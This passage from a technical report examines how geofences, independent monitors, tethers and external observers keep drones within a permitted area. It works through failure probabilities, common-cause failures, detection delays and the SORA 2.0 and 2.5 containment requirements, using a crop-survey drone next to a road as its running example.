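The relay also stays closed if the boundary is in the wrong place. Safeguard reads the boundary, the altitude limit and the aircraft's characteristics from files when it starts. Geuther's team recorded the reason for every setting in a spreadsheet and reviewed it together. Dill and colleagues apply the standards for airliners' navigation databases, which require evidence of seven qualities, including accuracy, completeness and a record of every change. These procedures make it unlikely that a coordinate changes by accident between the survey and the flight, but they offer less protection against an operator who mistakenly loads the boundary from an earlier job.

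A crew can catch that mistake on foot by carrying the drone towards the road with the box in bypass mode and the motors off. At walking pace and waist height, the drone would fall only about a metre further on, so the margin is mostly fixed allowances. With NASA's 10-metre landing buffer and 3 metres for position error, the test light should come on about 15 metres from the edge. If it comes on in the middle of the wheat, or not at all, the boundary or the position is probably wrong. This test takes a few minutes and checks more of the chain than any self-test, but the receiver may perform differently 30 metres up with the motors running.

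### The price in false trips

Every extra condition that opens the relay can also bring down a healthy drone. Suppose each GPS source drops out once in 500 flying hours. A fence with one source causes a false trip about once in 1,000 half-hour flights. A fence with two sources, either of which can open the relay, causes one about once in 500 flights. If the autopilot heads for the boundary once in 1,000 flights, the two-source fence destroys two healthy drones for every one it rightly stops.

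NASA's practice flights inside the search area, at up to 5 m/s and 30 metres, triggered no terminations. This is reassuring about the margin, but 4 hours of flying are very unlikely to reveal an event that happens once in 250 hours.

A fence can avoid some false trips by waiting to see whether a fault persists. One of Safeguard's files sets how long data from its navigation unit must keep failing their checks before the software reports a fault. But a vehicle moving at 10 m/s needs an extra 10 metres of margin for each second of waiting.

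A more expensive solution is to install three complete monitors and follow the majority. One faulty monitor then cannot bring the drone down or prevent a termination. Lundteigen and Rausand give an average probability of failure on demand of $(\lambda T)^2$ for this arrangement, and $(\lambda T)^2/3$ for two monitors, either of which can stop the drone. If $\lambda$ is 0.001 failures per hour and $T$ is 10 hours between tests, the probabilities are 0.0001 and 0.00003. By these formulas, the majority system is three times as likely to fail on demand as the pair, but 50 times less likely to fail than a single monitor.

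### Why a second monitor helps less than expected

These formulas hold only if the monitors fail independently. Zio (2025) shows how misleading this assumption can be in a student exercise. Each component in a system fails with a probability of 0.2, and the system fails only if they all do. The designer needs 15 components to bring the system's failure probability below one in 10 billion. But all 15 use the same power supply, which fails with a probability of one in 100,000. The system therefore fails 100,000 times as often as intended, and a sixteenth component would make no noticeable difference.

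The most common way to include shared causes is the beta-factor model, which Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, trace back to 1975. It assumes that a fraction $\beta$ of each monitor's failures come from causes that disable all the monitors at once. For two monitors, either of which can stop the drone, the average probability of failure on demand is

$$\frac{[(1-\beta)\lambda T]^2}{3} + \frac{\beta\lambda T}{2}.$$

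The left-hand term covers separate failures that happen to coincide, and the right-hand term covers failures that share a cause. The table uses the same failure rate of 0.001 per hour and a test every 10 hours.

| Arrangement | Separate failures | Shared causes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | | | 0.005 |
| Two monitors, nothing shared | 0.000033 | 0 | 0.000033 |
| Two monitors, β = 10% | 0.000027 | 0.0005 | 0.00053 |
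| Three monitors, any one can stop the drone, β = 10% | 0.0000002 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |

If failures had no shared causes, a second monitor would make the fence 150 times as reliable. With a $\beta$ of 10%, the improvement is less than tenfold, and a third monitor adds almost nothing. Shared causes contribute more than separate failures once $\beta$ exceeds about 0.7%. Frequent testing still helps, because it shortens how long a shared failure stays hidden. With a test before every half-hour flight, the total for two monitors falls to 0.000025, almost all of it from shared causes.

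The result depends heavily on $\beta$, and the published values come from industrial plants. Rausand and Lundteigen describe a checklist in IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems. The checklist gives $\beta$ values of 1 to 10% for sensors and for the devices that carry out the response, but they consider many of its questions ambiguous and its scores somewhat arbitrary.

Field data suggest higher values. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance reports from six oil and gas installations. They recommend values of 11% to 20%, depending on the equipment, whereas an industry handbook had given 5% to 7%. For instruments that measure pressure, level, temperature and flow, the value rose from 6% to 15%. In the example with two monitors, this raises the probability of failure on demand from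 0.00033 to 0.00077. The installations differed widely, and some had no shared failures in certain types of equipment, so the new values are rough averages.

A valve on an oil platform is a poor model for electronics on a drone. The drone's parts sit centimetres apart and go through the same vibration, heat and hard landings, so $\beta$ could well be higher. The model also can't represent an attack, such as false satellite signals that reach every receiver at once.

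### What the monitor may share with the autopilot

The same reasoning applies to the monitor and the autopilot. A shared GPS receiver is only one of the things that can create the need for the fence to act and disable it at the same time. Rausand and Lundteigen's list of things that can link failures includes staff, procedures and location as well as hardware and software.

| Shared item | How one event can affect both | Possible separation |
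|---|---|---|
| Power | A voltage dip restarts both processors | A separate battery for the monitor |
| Antenna | A damaged cable corrupts both positions | A second antenna elsewhere on the drone |
| Clock | Both treat an old position as a new one | A separate clock that checks the age of each position |
| Map | The route and the fence contain the same misplaced corner | A boundary that someone surveys and loads separately |
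| Software library | The same input crashes both programs | Different code for the same calculation |
| Crew | One person enters the same wrong setting twice | A second person who reads the values from the source |

A shared software library is easy to overlook when the monitor and the autopilot come from different companies. GPS satellites, for example, have traditionally broadcast the week number in ten bits, so the count returns to zero every 1,024 weeks, most recently in April 2019. Two receivers with the same outdated software can start reporting the wrong date at the same second, even if they have separate antennas and batteries.

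Separation also has drawbacks. Rausand and Lundteigen note that some industries avoid using different types of equipment for the same task because the added complexity can cause maintenance mistakes. For a small drone, a separate battery and a second antenna are cheap and address common faults. A second version of the boundary software is harder to justify if engineers have already verified the original thoroughly.

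### Who monitors the monitor?

A watchdog can also fail unnoticed. Its designers could add a second watchdog to monitor the first, but the second could fail unnoticed too, and so could any added after it.

Baumeister and colleagues accept that a monitor is a safety-critical component and must go through the same evaluation as the parts it checks. This is demanding at Volocopter, which aims for no more than one failure in a billion flying hours. *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility* (Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) assesses the language behind these monitors against DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software. For Safeguard, Dill and colleagues compared the running code with its mathematical specification on 500 polygons with 200 test points each. Wherever the results differed, the researchers checked that the point lay very close to an edge, where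 rounding could explain the difference.

One watchdog is usually enough, as a calculation shows. Suppose the monitor fails at a rate of 0.001 per hour, the watchdog fails at a tenth of that rate, and the watchdog detects 90% of the monitor's failures. The crew tests both every 10 hours. The average chance that the monitor has failed after its watchdog failed is about 0.0000015. The average chance that the monitor has failed in a way that even a working watchdog can't detect is 0.0005, more than 300 times as large. A second watchdog of the same type could reduce only the smaller number, so the designers would do better to work on the failures that the watchdog can't detect.

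The chain should still end in a part that needs no watchdog, because its most likely failures end the flight. A relay that a spring pulls open when the current stops comes close to this. If its coil breaks or its supply fails, the motors stop, though a large current can weld its contacts together. Two relays in series protect against a single weld if the crew tests each one separately before the flight. A single surge could weld both, so the designers still have to consider shared causes of failure.

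### When stopping is dangerous

All of these defaults assume that stopping the motors is safe. An aircraft above a crowd has no safe default state, because it would fall on someone if it lost power.

This objection is sound and can reverse the choice of default. Suppose the fence reports a fault once in 500 flights, on average halfway through, and the autopilot steers the drone toward the boundary once in 1,000 flights. If every fault report cuts the motors, 2,000 drones will crash in a million flights. If the drones keep flying without a fence, about one of them will escape. An operator flying over wheat may accept the 2,000 crashes to prevent that escape, but over a crowd the crashes would almost certainly injure far more people than the escape would.

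Continuing the flight is riskier if the same event can affect both the fence and the autopilot. If one report in ten came from a power fault that also sent the drone off course, continuing would lead to about 200 escapes. Letting the autopilot continue is therefore reasonable only if there is good evidence that the fault is confined to the fence.

The best response is often between the two. When the fence reports a fault, the autopilot can leave the populated area or land at a prepared spot. If the drone does neither, the cut-off is still available, unless the fault has disabled it too. ArduPilot's *Advanced Failsafe Configuration* shows how much the right default depends on the operation. The normal emergency functions are designed to save the aircraft. ArduPilot's developers added a different set for the Outback Challenge, a competition whose rules put the safety of the surrounding area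 first. These functions deliberately crash the aircraft if there is any risk that it will leave its permitted region.

An air taxi carrying passengers can't rely on cutting power. Its fence has to keep working after a failure, for example by using three monitors and acting on the majority result, and it has to hand control to a system that can still fly the aircraft. Torens and colleagues describe a monitor that switches to a recovery function, which returns the aircraft to a safe state. That function may need power, sensors and flight control for several minutes, so engineers have to verify much more than a relay. If the recovery function shares any of those resources with the main controller, one failure can disable both.

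## What can observers and limits outside the vehicle catch?

An observer beside the field can see that the drone is over the road even if every system on board places it over the wheat. In the earlier example, false satellite signals made the drone appear to be 130 metres from the western side when it was 180 metres away. The autopilot, the monitor and the pilot's map could all have shown 130, so comparing them would not have revealed the error. Cameras on the ground would have shown 180, because they do not use the drone's receiver, antenna or software.

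Outside systems can still share some errors with the drone. If they use the same boundary file, a mistake in that file affects both. Some outside systems locate a drone by comparing when its radio signal reaches several receivers. If those receivers set their clocks by GPS, GPS jamming can disrupt both them and the drone.

### Which methods measure the position?

The figures for radar, direction finding and cameras are rough, because they depend heavily on the equipment and the site.

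| Method | Range for a small drone | Delay | Where the position comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human observer | 200 to 300 m | A few seconds | The observer's own view |
| Radar | A few kilometres with a clear view | A few seconds | Its own measurement |
| Radio direction finding | A few kilometres, while the drone transmits | About a second | Its own measurement |
| Cameras | Hundreds of metres in good light | Under a second | Their own measurement |
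| Remote ID broadcast | About 1 km | About a second | The drone's report |
| Conformance monitoring | Wherever the drone has a network connection | Several seconds | Usually the drone's report |

Small drones are hard to see. In *Distance and Visual Angle of Line-of-Sight of a Small Drone* (2020), 24 people looked for a hovering 430-gram drone. The researchers estimated that an observer has a 50% chance of definitely seeing it at 228 metres. At 150 metres, almost nobody could hear it. The participants were looking for a drone and had unlimited time, so a busy observer would probably do worse. In tests by the Volpe Center (2019), a US government transport research centre, airport tower controllers detected small drones in only 19 of 72 cases.

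Observers also have to judge how far the drone is from the boundary. In *Aiding Depth Perception in Initial Drone Training* (2025), 38 novices estimated the gap between a drone and an obstacle without any aids. They were off by about 1.4 metres on average when the obstacle was 20 metres from them, and by 5.4 metres when it was 50 metres from them. Most underestimated the gap, which at a fence would cause early warnings rather than late ones. Rigby and Cheek found an average error of 50% when people judged the distance to aircraft between 650 metres and almost 10 kilometres away.

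An observer who stands on the boundary line doesn't have to estimate distances. Someone at the southern end of the survey drone's terminate boundary, looking north past two tall poles, only has to judge whether the drone is left or right of the poles.

Radar sends out radio pulses and times their echoes, so it can detect a drone that transmits nothing. The echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance. If a drone reflects a hundredth as much as a light aircraft, a radar that detects the aircraft at 10 kilometres detects the drone at only about 3 kilometres. At 1 kilometre, a one-degree error in direction moves the measured position sideways by 17 metres. Birds and trees also return echoes, so the software may wait for several sweeps before it reports a drone.

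Direction finders measure the direction a drone's radio signal comes from, and two of them at different sites can locate the drone where their bearings cross. They don't work if the drone's transmitter has failed.

Cameras measure direction much more precisely. If an image 4,000 pixels wide covers 60 degrees, one pixel corresponds to about 5 centimetres at 200 metres. Locating the drone takes two cameras, and darkness, fog or an obstacle can block their view. In *Borrowed Eyes* (2026), a four-legged robot tracked a tiny drone with its camera at close range while a person walked between them. The camera lost the drone for more than half a second 36 times, with the longest gap lasting 2.78 seconds. It found the drone again every time, with a median error of 66 millimetres. A drone flying at 10 m/s would travel 28 metres during the longest gap.

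### Systems that repeat the drone's report

Remote ID is a kind of electronic number plate for drones. The standards body ASTM defines two forms, one in which the drone broadcasts directly to nearby receivers and one that works over a network. The broadcast includes the drone's identity, position and velocity at least once a second. Dickerson, Guvenc and colleagues (2026) point out in *RSS-Based Verification of Drone Remote ID Position Claims with Unknown Transmit Power* that the position is the drone's own satellite fix, and that nothing in the message confirms the transmitter is really there. If false satellite signals mislead the drone's receiver, the drone broadcasts the false position.

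Even a position report that hasn't been falsified can be too inaccurate for a small field. The US rule, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires the reported position to be within 100 feet (30 metres) of the true one with 95% probability, but the alert limit in the NASA stadium example was 12 metres.

Conformance monitoring has the same weakness. A drone traffic service compares the positions a drone reports with its approved flight area and warns the operator if the drone leaves it. *When GNSS degradation affects more than navigation* (2026), a post on the RNTF foundation's blog, calls this weakness "garbage in, garbage out". According to *Why GPS-Only Solutions Are Not Enough*, an opinion article from Autonomy Global, the US Part 108 rule for flights beyond the pilot's sight does not require an independent check of reported positions.

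Crewed aviation has already had this problem. ICAO (2026), the United Nations aviation agency, reports that in March 2021 maintenance staff on a private yacht in the Netherlands accidentally switched on a jammer that the owner kept to ward off photographers' drones. For a few hours, it disrupted air traffic in several countries and caused gaps in the position broadcasts of 93 aircraft, whereas spoofing might have left no gaps to notice.

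These services can still catch failures in which the reported position is correct. If the onboard monitor freezes and the autopilot heads for the road, the reports show the drone leaving its area. They also show this if the crew loads the wrong boundary on board, provided the traffic service has the right one. Conformance monitoring is therefore a useful second monitor, but it does not measure the drone's position independently.

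### Checking a broadcast by its signal strength

A receiver can measure the strength of a Remote ID broadcast as well as decode it. Signals weaken with distance, so several receivers at known locations can check whether the measured strengths fit the reported position. Webb, Bjorkman and colleagues (2026), in *Remote ID Spoofing-Aware Trajectory Planning for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, use at least four receivers to solve for the drone's three coordinates and its transmit power. They developed the method to help other drones avoid one that broadcasts a false position, and tested it only in simulation.

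The differences in signal strength are small. In the model that Dickerson and colleagues use, a drone 200 metres from a receiver produces a signal about 2.9 decibels weaker than it would at 150 metres. Random variation has a standard deviation of 3.4 decibels, so one reading is not enough to distinguish the two distances. In their simulations, six receivers on a ring with a radius of 600 metres monitored a moving drone for 20 seconds. At a false-alarm rate of one per 1,000 tests, their method detected a false offset of 200 metres about 67% of the time.

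For small position errors, the evidence from signal strength shrinks roughly with the square of the error. Scaling the paper's result down on that basis suggests that a 12-metre error would take about two hours of broadcasts to detect reliably. Signal strength can therefore expose large errors, but it is not useful for enforcing a boundary at the edge of a field.

A larger position error is not always easier to detect either. The receivers don't know the drone's transmit power or how quickly its signal fades, and some combination of the two can explain most of the pattern that a distant false position produces. In the worst direction, no method of this kind can reach 90% detection at that false-alarm rate within 20 seconds, however large the error. The formula from Dickerson and colleagues still allows up to about 82% detection of such errors, so their term "undetectable" is too strong, though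 their own test would detect only about a quarter.

Hovering drones are harder to check because their distances to the receivers do not change. A 20-second window was long enough in only 60% of the area inside the ring, and three receivers were never enough. Adding the transmit power to the Remote ID message would be a simple change and would increase the evidence in the worst direction ninefold, as long as the stated power is true.

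### From detection to a stop

An outside system has to detect the problem, someone or something has to decide what to do, and a command has to reach the drone. The distance flown in the meantime is

$$v\,(t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{link}}).$$

The table uses invented delays for the survey drone flying at 10 m/s. The last column adds the 33 metres the drone could travel while falling from 30 metres in a 15-knot wind, but does not allow for measurement error.

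| Arrangement | Detect | Decide | Link | Flown before the stop | Margin needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras, automatic cut-off | 0.5 s | 0.1 s | 0.4 s | 10 m | 43 m |
| Radar, automatic cut-off | 3 s | 0.1 s | 0.4 s | 35 m | 68 m |
| Observer who calls the pilot | 1 s | 3 s | 0.5 s | 45 m | 78 m |
| Radar, a person decides | 3 s | 2 s | 0.5 s | 55 m | 88 m |
| Signal-strength test, automatic cut-off | 20 s | 0.1 s | 0.4 s | 205 m | 238 m |

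The field is 200 metres wide. An 88-metre margin on each side would leave a strip only 24 metres wide for the survey. The signal-strength test could not protect the road at all.

Official limits on communication delay may be far too loose for a small field. To avoid collisions with other aircraft, communication between a remote pilot and observers should take less than 15 seconds, according to *On SORA for High-Risk UAV Operations under New EU Regulations* (Habibi, Rao and colleagues, 2023). A drone flying at 10 m/s covers 150 metres in that time.

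### When the command link has failed too

A stop command is useless if it cannot reach the drone, and jamming can block the command link along with GPS.

Here too, designers can make the drone end its flight when it stops receiving a signal. The ground station sends a permission signal several times a second, which stops arriving if the station withdraws it or the link breaks. If the drone waits 2 seconds before acting, it needs another 20 metres of margin, and any link interruption longer than that wait causes a false trip.

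Without such a design, the people on the ground can only watch and raise the alarm. At 10 m/s, the drone flies 600 metres during a one-minute phone call.

### Cutting the radio link from the ground

Azeem, Tareen and Ullah (2026), in *GPS-Triggered Adaptive Trajectory Control and SDR-Based RF Jamming for UAV Geofencing*, propose a ground station that jams the radio link between a drone and its pilot when the drone crosses the fence. They argue that enforcement does not depend on the drone's cooperation. But the station gets the drone's position over Wi-Fi from a GPS unit on board. If the unit reports a false position inside the fence, or the Wi-Fi connection fails, the station won't detect the crossing. The paper leaves protection against spoofing to future work.

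Azeem and colleagues report that they cut the link in 19 of 20 trials within 50 metres, but the transmitter was switched off in the one trial counted as a failure. Three of the five trials they list took place on the ground, and they used only simulation to test the part of the system that slows the drone near the boundary.

The whole process takes 1.03 seconds, including the 1-second interval between GPS positions. At 50 m/s, the highest speed in the simulations, a drone travels 52 metres in that time.

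A drone may keep flying after it loses its link. The survey drone's autopilot needs no commands from a pilot, so the drone might continue towards the road, and the jamming could also block the pilot's stop command. The aircraft at Goodwood kept climbing after its crew lost control. A station triggered by radar or cameras would not depend on the drone's GPS, but the outcome would still depend on how the drone responds to a lost link.

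### Limits that need no detection

A tether limits how far a drone can fly, regardless of the position its receiver reports. Habibi and colleagues, at the University of Luxembourg, used one to get permission for research flights on a campus near an airport, with homes, schools and a tram line nearby. They tied the drone to a heavy weight on the ground with a 30-metre line. They also set a geofence in the autopilot, closed off a 5-metre buffer with barricades and posted two observers. If the line broke and the other measures failed, the pilot could end the flight by remote control.

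The tether matters because a drone at its top speed of 2 m/s would cross the 5-metre buffer in 2.5 seconds, which is probably too little time for an observer to warn the pilot and for the pilot to act.

Habibi and colleagues state that a drone would leave its permitted volume less than once in 10,000 flight hours, but they give no calculation. Showing this by flight tests alone would take about 30,000 hours without an escape. Testing the line and its attachments would be more practical. The strength the line needs depends heavily on the drone's speed. A 5-kilogram drone at 10 m/s has 250 joules of kinetic energy, and if the line stretches by 30 centimetres as it stops the drone, the average force is about 830 newtons. At 2 m/s, with the same stretch, it is about 33 newtons. The line must also withstand the pull of the motors, and the weight must be too heavy for the drone to drag or lift.

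The main drawback of a tether is its limited range. The line limits the distance from the anchor in every direction, so a drone at a height of 24 metres can move only 18 metres sideways, and one at 30 metres can only hover directly above the anchor. At 15 metres, the survey drone could reach 26 metres sideways. A circle of that radius covers about 2,100 of the field's 18,000 square metres, and the circles must overlap to avoid gaps, so the crew would need at least ten anchor positions. The line can also catch on trees or in the propellers. Underwater vehicles can use tethers too, but the line limits their range in a similar way and can snag on the seabed.

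A small battery or fuel tank limits how far a vehicle can escape, but only crudely. A drone flying at 10 m/s can travel 18 kilometres on 30 minutes of power. With only 3 minutes of power, it can still travel 1.8 kilometres, or further with a tailwind, and the crew would have to split a 20-minute survey into at least seven flights. Limiting fuel works better for a ground vehicle, which stays where it stops if it is on level ground, than for a boat, which would still drift.

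Nets and walls can enclose a small test area completely. A cage 20 by 20 metres and 10 metres high needs about 1,200 square metres of net, including the roof. Enclosing the survey field to a height of 30 metres would take about 38,000 square metres, plus poles strong enough to hold the net in the wind. A net along the road alone would be much cheaper, but the drone could fly over or round it. Solid walls may also block GPS. A concrete barrier for a ground vehicle can be low, but it must withstand a full-speed impact.

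Operators can also choose a site where an escape would harm nobody. A drone with 3 minutes of power at 10 m/s requires about 10 square kilometres of empty land in still air, and one with 30 minutes of power requires about 1,000. Deserts and military ranges can be large enough, but most farms and cities are not. Habibi and colleagues considered the area their drones could reach in three minutes at 2 m/s, which extends 360 metres beyond the buffer. A malfunctioning drone at 15 m/s would cover that distance in 24 seconds.

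## How much verification of the autonomy can a fence replace?

A fence around an unverified autopilot is worthwhile only if it saves more verification than it requires. Torens and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) expect such a saving, arguing that a highly assured monitor moves the verification effort from the whole aircraft to the monitor. Engineers have to develop the formal language for such monitors only once, and each new fence then needs only a new specification. Dill and colleagues at NASA also hoped that a contained drone would face lighter requirements.

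A fence could replace the most verification for learned controllers. Aviation risk analysis relies heavily on failure rates, but Schopferer, Donkels and colleagues write in *Machine Learning Applications in Unmanned Aviation* that how to determine these rates for learned components is an open question. They suggest restricting the operation instead and enforcing the restrictions with a certifiable monitor, which could simplify verification of everything else.

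### Demand rate times failure probability

The size of the saving follows from a short formula:

$$\text{escape rate} = \text{demand rate} \times \text{probability of failure on demand}$$

If the survey drone may cross the hard boundary at most once in 10,000 hours, and its autopilot heads for the boundary once in 10 hours, the fence may fail on at most one demand in 1,000, because 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001. To show this by testing with 95% confidence, the operator needs $n$ demands without a failure, where $0.999^n \le 0.05$, so $n$ must be at least about 3,000.

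With a better autopilot, the fence can be less reliable. The table shows several ways to reach the same limit. It assumes each test of the fence takes five minutes, the average length of NASA's 48 Safeguard flights.

| Autopilot heads for the boundary at most | Flying without a demand to show this | Fence may fail on | Successful tests to show this | Total flying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| once in 10 hours | 30 h | 1 demand in 1,000 | 3,000 (250 h) | 280 h |
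| once in 30 hours | 90 h | 1 in 333 | 1,000 (83 h) | 173 h |
| once in 100 hours | 300 h | 1 in 100 | 300 (25 h) | 325 h |
| once in 1,000 hours | 3,000 h | 1 in 10 | 30 (2.5 h) | about 3,000 h |
| once in 10,000 hours | 30,000 h | no fence needed | none | 30,000 h |

The combination that needs the least flying takes about 170 hours, compared with 30,000 hours without a fence. Each of the two results holds with 95% confidence, so both hold with at least 90% confidence. The saving recurs with every software update. A new version of the autopilot has to fly the 90 hours again, but the 1,000 tests of the fence stay valid as long as nobody changes the fence and the new version doesn't approach the boundary in ways the tests didn't cover, such as at a higher speed.

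However, the formula assumes that whatever sends the drone towards the road leaves the fence intact. Events that do both need a term of their own:

$$\text{escape rate} = \lambda_D \times \text{PFD} + \lambda_C$$

Here $\lambda_D$ is the rate of ordinary demands, PFD is the probability of failure on demand, and $\lambda_C$ is the rate of events that both create a demand and disable the fence, such as false satellite signals that reach both receivers. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) gives other examples for learned systems, where a safety filter that uses the same corrupted camera images or the same map as the planner can make the same mistake.

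Testing the fence does not reduce $\lambda_C$, however many tests are run. To show by flying that $\lambda_C$ is below 0.0001 per hour, the operator would need 30,000 hours without an escape, the same number as without a fence. The saving in the table therefore depends on an argument from the design that the autopilot and the fence share nothing that could plausibly make both fail. If that argument is wrong, the 170 hours of testing will probably not reveal it.

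### What ten successful triggers show

Published tests are still far from these numbers. Geuther and colleagues report ten successful triggers for Safeguard, only two of which cut the motors. Ten successes are compatible with a failure probability of up to 26%, since $0.74^{10}$ is about 0.05. If the ten don't include the four practice runs before the live terminations, there were 14 successes, and the limit falls to 19%. Only the two flights that cut the motors tested the whole chain down to the falling drone, and two successes are compatible with a failure probability of up to 78%.

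If an autopilot headed for the boundary once every 10 hours, a fence that failed to stop it 26% of the time would let the drone escape about every 39 hours. Safeguard probably fails much less often than that. The NASA team was testing whether it could contain a drone in a small area, which takes far fewer flights than measuring its reliability. But these flights don't establish the failure probability needed to justify verifying the autopilot less.

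Most of the 3,000 tests need not be flights, because engineers can test the parts separately. A relay that switches every 10 seconds on a bench completes 3,000 cycles in about eight hours. Engineers can avoid firing 3,000 single-use cutters by putting two on the cable, each with its own firing circuit. If the two fail independently, each can be allowed to fail up to 3% of the time, which takes only about 100 firings to show. Repeating a test is little use for the software, which normally gives the same result for the same inputs, so it still needs proofs and varied simulations.

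The failure probabilities of the parts add up, so each part needs a stricter limit than the whole fence. Bench tests also miss faults that arise only when the parts work together on a vibrating drone, so they can replace most, but not all, of the flights.

### From SORA 2.0 to SORA 2.5

SORA, the method European and UK regulators use, relies mostly on the argument from the design and does not ask operators for 3,000 tests. It sets requirements for keeping the aircraft inside the operational volume (the normal flight volume plus the contingency volume) and inside the ground risk buffer.

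Torens and colleagues quote the containment rules of SORA 2.0, which dates from 2019. No probable failure of the drone, or of an external system that supported it, was allowed to lead outside the operational volume. Three stricter requirements applied in riskier cases, such as next to gatherings of people or busy airspace:

- The drone had to leave the operational volume less than once in 10,000 flight hours.
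- No single failure was allowed to lead outside the ground risk buffer.
- Software whose errors could directly lead outside the buffer had to follow a standard that the authority recognised.

The limit of once in 10,000 hours applies to the edge of the operational volume, a different line from the one for the similar limit in the calculation above. Termination begins only when the drone leaves that volume, so a cut-off that acts there cannot help to meet the limit. Meeting it requires either a reliable autopilot or a fence that turns the drone back before it reaches that edge.

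An independent fence reduces the verification the autopilot needs mainly because of the word "directly" in the requirement on software. A programming error in the autopilot cannot by itself take the aircraft outside the buffer, because the fence would have to fail too. Torens and colleagues conclude that a monitored aircraft meets both this requirement and the one on single failures, and that its autopilot software therefore does not need to follow the standard. They found no explicit requirement for how thoroughly the monitor must be checked, but they recommend developing it to the stricter standard, using formal methods.

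SORA 2.5 replaced the two sets of rules with three levels of containment. In the EU, Decision 2025/018/R introduced them through EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025). The UK's version is in the CAA's *Containment requirements*, under its Decision No. 46.

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the operational volume | No probable single failure leads outside, or less than once in 1,000 hours | Same as low | No remote single failure leads outside, or less than once in 10,000 hours |
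| Once outside | The flight ends immediately | Same as low | Same as low |
| Width of the buffer | One-to-one rule, or an accepted calculation | Must also allow for probable failures, weather and the drone's behaviour during termination | Same as medium |
| Leaving the buffer | No requirement | No single failure leads outside, and critical software follows an accepted standard | Same as medium |
| Evidence in the EU | Declaration, supported by a design appraisal and a test of the termination | Supporting evidence, with flight tests or a validated simulation of the termination | EASA verifies the design, and the national authority or a body it appoints validates the rest |
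| Evidence in the UK | Evidence that the CAA assesses | The same, with flight tests or a validated simulation | The same, and the CAA checks continuing compliance |

A "probable" failure is one that engineers expect at least once in the life of a single drone. A "remote" failure is unlikely in the life of one drone but likely to occur several times across all drones of the type.

The design appraisal can be short. Both authorities accept a written explanation, with diagrams, of how the system works and why it meets the requirement. It has to cover claims of independence and outside events that could defeat them, such as hail, ice or electromagnetic interference. This addresses $\lambda_C$, the term that tests of the fence cannot reduce, but only for the events its author thought to include.

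To meet the ban on single failures, both authorities accept an independent termination system, a second flight control system that ends the flight in a controlled way, or a tether. The CAA also accepts a fail-safe health monitor that reacts when a critical function such as navigation fails.

### The number is optional

In SORA 2.0, the stricter rules imposed both the numerical limit and the ban on single failures. In SORA 2.5, the operator can choose to meet either a numerical limit on leaving the operational volume or a qualitative test. At the medium level, the numerical limit is also ten times looser than the old strict limit.

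A design can pass the qualitative test and still fail the numerical one. For example, a drone with a life of 500 flying hours might have four unrelated faults, each of which sends it out of its volume once in 2,000 hours. None of the four is probable in the life of one drone, so the design passes the qualitative test. Together, they would take the drone outside once in 500 hours, which is twice the rate that the numerical limit allows for low and medium containment.

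The qualitative test also suits learned controllers badly. EASA defines a failure as something that stops a component from working as intended, and adds that errors can cause failures but are not failures themselves. If a neural network steers towards the road because the crop looks unlike its training images, that is an error on a literal reading, and the test for single failures does not cover it. The requirement on software errors applies only at the medium and high containment levels, and only to errors that lead directly outside the buffer. For low containment, an operator could therefore meet the wording without considering how often the network makes such mistakes. The numerical option would include them, but operators do not have to use it.

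ASTM F3269 was written for this kind of component. It is a standard practice for keeping aircraft within safe bounds when they contain functions too complex to verify in the usual way. Schopferer and colleagues list it among the efforts to standardise runtime monitoring as a way to contain otherwise unsafe systems. The EASA and CAA containment criteria do not name a standard for critical software, so an operator who wanted to rely on F3269 would need the authority to accept it. Following a standard should make errors in the monitor less likely, but it doesn't provide a failure probability for the formula.

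### The official exchange rate

SORA sets out how much fence an operator needs for a given level of confidence in the rest of the operation. It assigns each operation a specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL) from I to VI, based on the risk to people on the ground and to other aircraft. A higher SAIL requires more evidence that the operation will stay under control. At SAIL I and II, the operator normally does not have to show the authority that the designers considered the drone's safety and reliability as a system. At SAIL V and VI, the drone needs a type certificate, the kind of approval that airliners have.

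The SAIL depends on the people inside the operational volume and its buffer. The containment level then depends on the SAIL and on how many people live in the adjacent area, which extends as far as the drone could fly in three minutes at top speed, but at least 5 kilometres and at most 35. This is EASA's table for a drone up to 3 metres across, if buildings do not protect the people nearby:

| SAIL | Under 500 people per km² | Under 5,000 | Under 50,000 | No upper limit |
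|---|---|---|---|---|
| I and II | Low | Medium | High | Not allowed under SORA |
| III | Low | Low | Medium | Not allowed under SORA |
| IV | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| V and VI | Low | Low | Low | Low |

Large outdoor gatherings within a kilometre can raise the level. In the table, a drone that flies over empty land beside a town of 4,000 people per square kilometre can stay in SAIL II if its containment is medium. With low containment, it needs SAIL III, which requires much more evidence about the drone, the crew and the procedures. At SAIL V and VI, a better fence gains the operator nothing, because the rest of the operation already has to be very reliable. Torens and colleagues, working from SORA 2.0, similarly expect monitoring to be most useful in SAIL I to IV and much less relevant above that, where the effort goes into reliable flight control.

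A rough calculation suggests that medium containment is about right for a small drone. Suppose the drone flies beyond the buffer once in 100,000 hours, EASA's limit for a typical operation, and then crashes at a random place among 5,000 people per square kilometre. If it hits everyone within 10 square metres, it hits 0.05 people per crash on average, which works out to one person in 2 million flight hours. EASA's target is fewer than one death on the ground in a million hours. A 3-metre drone endangers a larger area, so it would come closer to one death in a million hours or exceed that rate, unless some of the people it hit survived.

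The survey drone is less than a metre across, so low containment is enough even in SAIL I or II, unless the adjacent area is extremely crowded. Low containment requires a way to end the flight but not an independent fence. EASA averages the population over the whole adjacent area because it assumes that a runaway drone flies in a random direction for a random time. That assumption is reasonable for a drone that has lost control completely. But many escapes are probably overshoots of a few metres, which would end on the road. The buffer is meant to contain these overshoots, so its width matters more for this drone than the containment level.

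### When nobody knows the demand rate

The most serious objection to verifying the autopilot less is that the calculation needs a demand rate, and there is no reliable estimate of that rate for an unverified autopilot. If an operator assumes one demand in 1,000 hours and the true rate is one in 10, escapes are 100 times as frequent as planned.

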